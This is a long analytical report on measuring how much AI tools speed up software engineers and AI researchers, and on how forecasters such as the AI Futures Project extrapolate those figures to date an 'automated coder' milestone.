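To estimate how much this kind of code inflates the figures, Kwa divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes work much more. If researchers used to spend equal time on each, producing eight times as much code implies that AI speeds up low-stakes coding about 23 times and high-stakes coding less than 3 times. By Kwa's formula, the total code is then worth about 6 times as much as before. The drop from 8 to 6 times is modest because Kwa assumes that people divide their time well and that AI helps at least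 somewhat with high-stakes code.

Epoch AI has a similar concern about its estimates of how long contributions to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. It treats them as an upper limit on the time saved because engineers without AI would build less, or build differently. The human-only company in the automated coder test also works without AI. It would not write the extra tools, so an AI-only company gets credit for them only if they speed up its research.

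A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* asked whether low-value code might still be a real gain, because a researcher can start several agents on experiments without coordinating with engineers. Such code can be a real gain, and it counts towards passing if it makes the AI-only company faster. But the gain is small if the code doesn't help with the tasks that limit the company's output. If the hypothetical AI became twice as good at the easy 90% of tasks, the AI-only company's output would rise by only about 2%.

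## Measuring how much AI speeds up engineers today

To measure how much AI speeds up engineers, researchers need to compare their work with what engineers do without AI. Experimenters forbid developers to use AI on some tasks, while companies ask their staff to imagine working without it. Other researchers compare AI users' output with output from past years or from colleagues who haven't adopted the tools. One trial found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, while another study found that developers with AI produced 17 times as many lines of code. The results differ partly because the models improved and partly because the researchers measured different things.

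### Trials with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. The AI they used was mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

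Tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) when the developers could use AI, an uplift of 0.84x. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. They therefore overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't appear faster by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. But 16 people is a small sample, fewer than half of them had used Cursor before, and AI helps less when someone already knows a codebase very well. The models are also long out of date. The trial remains relevant for the gap it found between how fast the developers worked and how fast they thought they worked.

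METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, which the AI Futures Project cites as 1.04x to 1.2x. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

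METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

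Leaving out a few tasks can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 with it, an uplift of 2.1x. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the study, the measured uplift is only 1.1x. METR notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the bias could still be large if the gains are concentrated in that minority. On the other hand, a developer without AI might never have spent 20 hours on the big task, in which case 2.1x would be too high.

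Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

It is considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials that assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder because anyone who joined might have to give up AI throughout.

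### Asking the staff

Surveys can estimate the speedup without requiring anyone to give up AI. The AI Futures Project uses two surveys of Anthropic's employees. The first asked about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and drew its respondents from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Their median estimate was a 1.25x speedup. In the second, from March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

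The two groups are not comparable. Heavy users probably gain more from AI than their colleagues, so surveying the same group both times might have shown an even steeper rise. But Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview internally only in late February, so the respondents in March had used it for a few weeks at most.

Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x. It doubts everyone thought carefully about the question, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as the open-source developers in 2025, the true figure would be about 2.7x. That factor may be too high or too low for people who use AI all day.

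METR had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to them. The review doesn't cover Mythos Preview, and 130 people is a respectable sample of one company's research teams. But a larger sample doesn't help if most of them misjudge how fast they would be without AI, and an engineer who hasn't written code by hand for months has little basis for judging that.

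METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. Kwa, apparently referring to the same survey, puts the average self-reported uplift at around 2x. That is half the figure from Anthropic's poll, but METR's respondents were more varied, and most presumably didn't have Mythos Preview.

### An expert's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates are lower than those of Anthropic's staff, mainly because he asks a different question. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he puts the speedup of research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the start of April. Engineering here includes coding, deciding what to build, designing the code and meeting with other engineers.

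People who estimate how much AI speeds them up usually ask how long their current work would take without it. Greenblatt thinks the answer might be 3 to 20 times as long. He prefers to ask how much faster an engineer would have to work, at everything, for the extra speed to be as useful to her as her AI tools.

An engineer who uses AI to produce in a five-day week what would have taken her five weeks by hand could truthfully report an uplift of 5x. But much of that output might be dashboards and small tools that she would never have built by hand because they weren't worth the time. If the week's output is worth as much to her as eight days of ordinary work, her uplift is 1.6x by Greenblatt's measure.

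He also deducts for quality, because AI-written code is generally sloppier and often nobody fully understands it. These problems matter less in AI research than in most software, since many experiments are small and self-contained.

Greenblatt's question is the right one for the automated coder test, in which the human-only company can choose its own work. But he presents the figures as best guesses, mostly without arguments, and he wrote the post before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He also thinks the gain is larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much smaller at Google DeepMind than at either. The AI Futures Project cites his private estimate of 1.7x for all the labour in AI research, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

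### Converting lines of code into research

Anthropic counted the code its engineers merged, so its figure of an eightfold increase per engineer doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Merged code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them, but it also says 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

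Kwa's note from July 2026 converts the count into researcher uplift, U, meaning how much faster a researcher would have to do everything to achieve the same gain:

U = M^β

M is the multiple of code produced, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5,

U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

so a researcher would achieve as much as one who worked 2.83 times as fast without AI. This assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, U would be about 3.2.

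The formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other research work. Kwa shows that this choice hardly affects the result, since U stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. U changes little because two effects nearly cancel. A lower elasticity implies that AI speeds up each hour of coding more, but also that researchers spend less time coding. A higher elasticity implies the reverse.

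The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. U would be 1.9 at β = 0.3 and 4.3 at β = 0.7.

The conversion is also much less informative about coding uplift, which the AI Futures Project needs for its forecast. The speedup per hour of coding is

coding uplift = M × (share of time spent coding before AI) / (share now)

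If Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and now spend 17%, coding uplift is more than 23x. If they now spend 83%, it is 4.8x. Anthropic has the data to narrow this range but hasn't published it.

These calculations treat a line written by AI as equivalent to a line written by a person. The main objection is that AI may use more lines to do the same work. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy", but it gives an idea of the size of the problem. The table applies his formula to all three quarters, with and without a discount based on that estimate.

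| Quarter | Code per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift, lines taken at face value | Researcher uplift, if AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.2x |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.8x |
| Q2 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 2.1x |

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent rise in output. AI was already writing most of the code when output was at 2.5x, and he has heard that the newest models are not much wordier than the previous ones. Still, he accepts that code could become more bloated as people stop reading it.

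The other big discount is for code that does little for research. Allowing for a larger speedup on low-stakes code lowers the estimate to 2.3x to 2.7x, and adding the discount for wordiness lowers it to 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, a little below the undiscounted figure, and notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Moderate discounts are enough to produce a much lower number than Kwa's. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7x and researcher uplift to 1.6x.

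### From code to finished software

More code speeds up a company only if the rest of the organisation can use it. Software developers submit their work as pull requests, sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

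Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09x, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's output before adopting AI, and with that of colleagues in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. This comparison gives their main estimate of 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, give average effects of about 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss part of a gain that grows with practice. In their data, the effect reached 1.5x after three months of use and 2x after nine.

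The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the public target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked slightly more days, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the additional code.

AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits the result of METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. Most code at frontier AI companies is fairly new, so the trials may understate the gain there even without the selection problem.

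Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss code that is merely hard to maintain. Part of the measured speedup therefore comes from doing less human review. If automated review isn't good enough to make up for this, engineers will lose some of the time saved to fixing problems later.

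Human review of code may be declining in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests included AI-written code; the true share is unknown because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The rate was lowest for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, and fell below 30%. Only about 50% of this group's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain their low rate.

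In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain from AI through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The figures below are for developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

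| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work at the later stages, which AI had sped up much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. That is half of Kwa's minimum estimate of 0.5 for the elasticity between coding and other research, though his figure would be lower if the code were wordy.

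The 30% rise in releases doesn't measure coding uplift, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. Developers could be doing far more than 30% extra useful work. But Demirer and colleagues found that although more new apps have appeared in app stores since mid-2025, the total use of new apps in their first three months after launch has not risen.

The last part of this decline may not apply to an AI company's experiment code, which doesn't need an audience, but the first part probably does. Anthropic's eightfold figure is a count of lines of code, which is a poor guide to how much work people have completed when lines rise 17-fold and pull requests only 2.5-fold.

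### Why the figures differ

| Evidence | Period | What the figure measures | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 16 developers | February–June 2025 | Speed on fixed tasks | 0.84x | Too low for newer code and practised users |
| Trial with 57 developers | From August 2025 | Speed on fixed tasks | 1.04x and 1.22x | Too low |
| Survey of Anthropic's heaviest users | Autumn 2025 | Self-reported uplift | 1.25x | Probably too high |
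| Poll of 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Self-reported output | 4x | Too high |
| Greenblatt's judgement | April 2026 | Speed at all engineering | 1.6x | Unknown |
| Kwa's conversion of Anthropic's code count | April–June 2026 | Speed at all research work | About 2.5x | Probably too high |
| Study of 802 developers | To April 2026 | Number of pull requests | 1.46x | Unclear |
| Study of GitHub developers | 2022–2026 | Commits; releases | 2.8x; 1.3x | Commits too high, releases too low |

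Kwa's figure covers a researcher's whole job, so it implies a much larger coding uplift than the 2x that Daniel Kokotajlo uses in the AI Futures Project's forecast. If coding was half the job and AI helped with nothing else, a researcher uplift of 2.5x would require a coding uplift of about 6x, and a coding uplift of 2x would make a researcher only 1.4 times as productive. Greenblatt's figure is for engineering, which covers more than coding but less than the whole job. He estimates that AI speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x.

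People may also disagree about what "four times as much output" means. If an employee means that she works four times as fast, she is claiming a serial uplift of 4x. If she means that AI is like having three extra copies of herself, she is claiming a parallel uplift of 4x, which is only 2x in serial terms. The published wording of Anthropic's poll allows both readings, so some respondents may unknowingly agree with Kokotajlo.

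Counting work that no one would have done without AI inflates the figures further. In April 2026, Anthropic used Claude to make more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Dividing four years by the time the engineer spent would give a very large uplift, but Anthropic would almost certainly not have spent four years on those errors without AI. Anthropic tried to exclude such cases from its poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. The trials exclude many of them by fixing the tasks in advance.

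### The range that the evidence allows

This evidence is compatible with a serial coding uplift of about 1.5x to 6x at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. The bottom of the range is slightly below Greenblatt's April estimate. METR's trial results are even lower, but they come from weaker models and probably miss the largest gains. Kwa's 2.5x figure for researchers implies the top of the range.

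The coding uplift is most likely between 2x and 4x. Kwa's estimate falls in that range after reasonable discounts for wordy and low-value code, and so does the poll after a discount for overconfidence. Greenblatt's 1.6x is lower, but it is for a broader kind of work and an earlier date. By Kwa's formulas, a coding uplift of 2x to 4x would make Anthropic's research 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, which is consistent with the company's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. Companies with weaker models, or less practice in using them, probably have a coding uplift below 2x.

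That is a wide range for a number that forecasts depend on, especially since a serial uplift of 6x would equal a parallel uplift of 36x under the square-root rule, slightly more than the 32x that the AI Futures model associates with the automated coder.

Better data would narrow this uncertainty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. One is how researchers divide their time, recorded by software instead of recalled in a survey. Chan and colleagues consider this feasible if companies can deal with the privacy concerns. Comparing the share of time spent coding before and after AI would make it possible to convert Anthropic's code count into an estimate of coding uplift, though someone would still have to measure how wordy the code is. The paper also suggests regular staff surveys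 that ask about different kinds of research work separately, which would address part of METR's criticism.

Another of their proposals, which is much closer to the automated coder test, is to give the same AI research tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Unlike the uplift figures, this three-way trial would measure how well AI does without engineers, at least on tasks small enough to fit in an experiment. Recruiting skilled engineers is expensive, but where researchers have already timed people on a set of tasks, running AI on the same set costs little more. The results would depend heavily on which tasks the organisers chose and how good the human participants were. Short, well-defined tasks would favour AI working alone. Ambiguous projects that take months would favour teams that include people, but no trial of this kind has covered such projects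 yet.

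## Turning measurements into a date for the milestone

A coding uplift of 2x to 4x is well short of the 20x or 32x that the AI Futures Project associates with the automated coder. To put a date on the milestone, forecasters also have to estimate how fast uplift is growing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how fast uplift, METR's time horizon and the leading AI company's revenue are growing.

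For each quantity, forecasters need its current value, its growth rate, and the value it will have when an automated coder arrives. They can measure the first two, at least roughly. The third is mostly a matter of judgement, because nobody has yet seen a company cross the threshold.

| Method | Quantity | Value at the threshold | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Speedup that engineers get from AI | 20x, or 32x in the full model | Kokotajlo chose 20x; 32x follows from the model's other settings |
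| Time horizon | Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 1 working year, or 125 | Kokotajlo chose 1, Lifland 125 |
| Revenue | Annualised revenue of the leading AI developer | A multiple of today's revenue | Each forecaster guesses |

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The simplest version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one. An AI that gives engineers no help has an uplift of 1x, so subtracting one leaves the AI's own contribution, which Lifland and colleagues assume grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at the threshold and d is the number of months the contribution takes to double, the automated coder arrives after

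d × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were 2x for today's uplift, 20x for the threshold and five months for the doubling time. The AI's contribution (uplift minus one) must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. On this path, uplift reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, then more than doubles in the last six months.

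The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x today | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Threshold is 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, because the AI's contribution is growing fast by then. Today's uplift matters much more. The dates for 1.2x and 4x are 20 months apart, and the evidence doesn't completely rule out either value.

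Extending Kokotajlo's curve back in time gives a rough check on his inputs. It implies an uplift of about 1.2x in August 2025, when METR began its second trial, and METR measured 1.04x and 1.22x. For March and April 2026, it implies about 1.5x, close to Greenblatt's 1.6x for engineering but far below the 4x that Anthropic's research staff reported in March. His inputs therefore fit the lower estimates much better than they fit the survey.

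The survey has more influence on his doubling time. Between Anthropic's two staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the AI's contribution grew from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling every two months. But the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Lifland and colleagues adjust for this by treating Mythos Preview as though it had come out when the trend predicted, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think growth is slower.

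The group accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the bias had become considerably worse. That holds if employees always exaggerate the AI's contribution by the same factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by the same factor. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their total speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 1.25x figure for Anthropic's heaviest users in autumn 2025 by 1.5 gives 0.83x, which would mean that AI was slowing them down. Its contribution would then be negative, so it would be impossible to calculate a doubling time from it.

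Even small errors in the first survey matter, because its result was so close to 1x. If the true uplift in autumn 2025 was 1.5x and the later figure of 4x was right, the doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 3.5. If the true uplift was 1.1x, the doubling time would be about 2.6 months. Much of the estimated growth rate therefore depends on what 30 heavy users of Claude Code thought about their own productivity.

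The difference between parallel and serial uplift adds another uncertainty. If Kokotajlo's 2x is a serial uplift and his 20x is a parallel one, they shouldn't be used in the same formula. The 2x would be equivalent to a 4x parallel uplift. If the parallel contribution also doubled every five months, the automated coder would then arrive in 13 months instead of 21.

The full model replaces the fixed doubling time with one that shrinks as AI approaches full automation. It also allows for changes in the supply of chips and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. According to the AI Futures Project, growth in the full model stays close to exponential until shortly before the threshold, so the simple formula is a good guide to which inputs matter.

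### Extrapolating the time horizon

The time horizon's present value is fairly well measured, but its value at the threshold is very uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must become about 645 times as long, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months and put the automated coder in June 2029.

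Kokotajlo previously required a time horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. In the simple calculation, this change brings the milestone forward by about six months. The new requirement may well be right, but it is a judgement about what an automated coder needs, and changing it would move the date even if the trend in time horizons had stayed the same.

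At the same time, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. METR had released a new version of its tests that showed a faster trend, and the newest models had stayed on that trend. With a doubling time of 4 months, reaching a one-year horizon would take 37 months, compared with 51 months at the earlier estimate of 5.5.

Lifland requires an 80% horizon of 125 years, which is the labour of 250 engineers working for six months. In comments on the April update, he attributes much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to how each of them counts work that many people do in parallel. He also holds an automated coder to a higher standard of reliability than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo further argues that the AI only needs to handle tasks up to the point where its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do, but Lifland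 says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

Going from 1 year to 125 years takes about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's rate. But when Lifland made this change in the full model, the date moved only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. This is because the model assumes superexponential growth, meaning that each doubling of the time horizon tends to take less time than the last.

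The table shows how much this assumption matters. Its calculations start from METR's May 2026 horizon, with a first doubling that takes four months. The AI Futures model applies the same idea to effective compute instead of calendar time.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a 1-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 | 33 |
| The same time | 37 | 65 |
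| 10% more time than the last | 57 | 149 |

In its note on its simpler timelines model, METR criticises the AI Futures model for its sensitivity to this assumption. Changing the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier or harder could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate this parameter well. Kokotajlo found a smaller but still large effect in the December 2025 model. With his other settings unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the predicted date was 2030.

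The pseudonymous blogger titotal had criticised superexponential growth in the earlier AI 2027 model, in which each doubling could take 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, or 40 months if the first doubling takes four. The starting horizon makes little difference. An AI that starts with a horizon of one second would reach a horizon of one working year in 36 months, only 11 months later than an AI that starts at three hours. If every doubling took four months, the AI that starts at one second would need 91 months.

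That is a serious objection to this particular curve, because today's abilities ought to affect a forecast more than that. But the objection doesn't show that the time horizon grows exponentially. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite. Greenblatt thinks progress on easily checked software tasks is already superexponential, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. The date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which neither argument establishes.

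By the same reasoning, if a horizon is the task length beyond which you would do better to hire a person, an AI that is better than people at every length has no finite horizon. But an automated coder only has to keep up with engineers whose projects last months or a few years, so a long enough finite horizon should be sufficient. Nobody knows how long that horizon has to be, or whether 80% is the right success rate. A company that fails at one large project in five might still keep pace if it can quickly start again, but not if it discovers the failure a year later.

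METR's tasks may also not represent an AI company's work. In the Redwood Research post on large software tasks, Greenblatt estimates that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. That would delay the automated coder by four to six months in the simple calculation. On software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he estimates horizons about 20 times longer, equivalent to 17 months of progress.

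Greenblatt didn't think the gap on internal tasks was growing quickly. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks its models can complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, subtracting a few months' progress won't correct the forecast. A horizon that doubled every eight months would take over six years to reach a working year, even starting from METR's figure. But the data cover only a few months at one company.

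### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method starts from the leading AI developer's annual revenue. Lifland and colleagues relate this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. If both trends continued, revenue would grow 10x a year, as Anthropic's has for several years. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon, and their median estimates for the current rate are 5x to 7x a year.

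They then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an automated coder. Reaching ten times today's revenue would take 12 months if revenue grew 10x a year, 14 months at 7x and 17 months at 5x. Reaching a hundred times today's revenue would take twice as long. Choosing a hundred instead of ten therefore moves the date back by at least a year, and the definition of the automated coder gives no basis for choosing between them.

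Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than the other two quantities. It can rise because a company uses a larger share of its chips to serve customers or raises its prices. A company could also keep its best coding system for its own research, and that system would bring in no revenue even if it passed the test.

Relating revenue to capability instead of to the calendar lets the model account for a slowdown in data centre construction, which a straight extrapolation over time would miss. If construction slows, the model predicts slower gains on the index and therefore slower revenue growth. But the link between capability and revenue may change, and the forecasters' lower growth estimates are an intuitive allowance for that.

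### Agreement between the methods

Each forecaster takes a weighted average of the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. All three methods gave similar dates in August, which surprised the forecasters. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without working out the results first, and was struck that the methods had "independently" given almost the same answer. This made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

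The agreement is weak evidence because, although the three methods use different data, the same people chose the parameters, and each method has at least one that they could reasonably have set very differently. In the simple calculation, required horizons of one month and 125 years give dates three and a half years apart. Forecasters who already expect an automated coder around 2028 may find a one-year horizon more plausible than a 125-year one without noticing why. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

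The three methods also share most of the steps that turn their inputs into dates. In the full model, each method helps set the level of capability an automated coder requires, and the same projections of chips, staff and software progress then determine when AI reaches that level. If those projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. Halstead notes that the projections had not changed since December.

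Kokotajlo's fourth method compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario had an automated coder arriving at the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication. At 75% of that pace, the milestone would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

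This method is more independent than the others in that it doesn't need a threshold for uplift, horizon or revenue. But it assumes that the scenario described the right amount of progress between April 2025 and the automated coder, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write that scenario. The date also depends on the choice of measures. One was public awareness of AI, which has no obvious effect on how soon AI can replace engineers. In the comments on a forum copy of the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters suggested that perhaps they should have left this measure out, which would have produced an earlier date.

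A better test of the methods is how well they predict measurements that forecasters haven't yet seen. The AI Futures Project later judged that its earlier AI 2027 model had done poorly. When it replaced the model in December 2025, the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder moved five years later. The group attributes about two of those years to the new model's smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development. The old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated the early speedup. New parameter estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the addition of experiment compute each added about a year. Corrections to the model therefore changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did.

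### The published forecasts

Before publishing the model's output, the forecasters adjust it for whatever they think it leaves out. The table shows the results for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 | April 2030 |
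| Halstead | None | None | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 | October 2070 |

The last two columns are from August. For Lifland's December median, the April update gives early 2032, slightly sooner than the December post itself.

Kokotajlo took the model's result, moved it one month earlier to reflect the comparison with AI 2027, and narrowed the range a little because the methods agreed. Lifland moved his dates later, mainly because he expects the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, and thinks his later date has proved more accurate than the model's. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he reduced its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost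 90% to 80%.

Lifland's median has moved about two and a half years earlier since December, but his 10% date has stayed around mid-2027. He now thinks the automated coder is more likely to arrive around 2030, but not much more likely to arrive within a year. In August he still gave a one in ten chance that the milestone would come after 2070, which shows how little he thinks the extrapolations can rule out.

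Until August, the group hadn't been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. For the August forecasts, the group assumed that progress would go as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects a pause or strict regulation should expect later dates. The August medians are also hard to compare with the earlier ones, because leaving out possible slowdowns makes a forecast earlier even if nothing else changes.

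The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts was still more than two years in August. In April, Lifland attributed it to their different doubling times and required horizons, along with a difference in intuition he called "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating recent progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts for a later milestone were not converging, one of the forecasters agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

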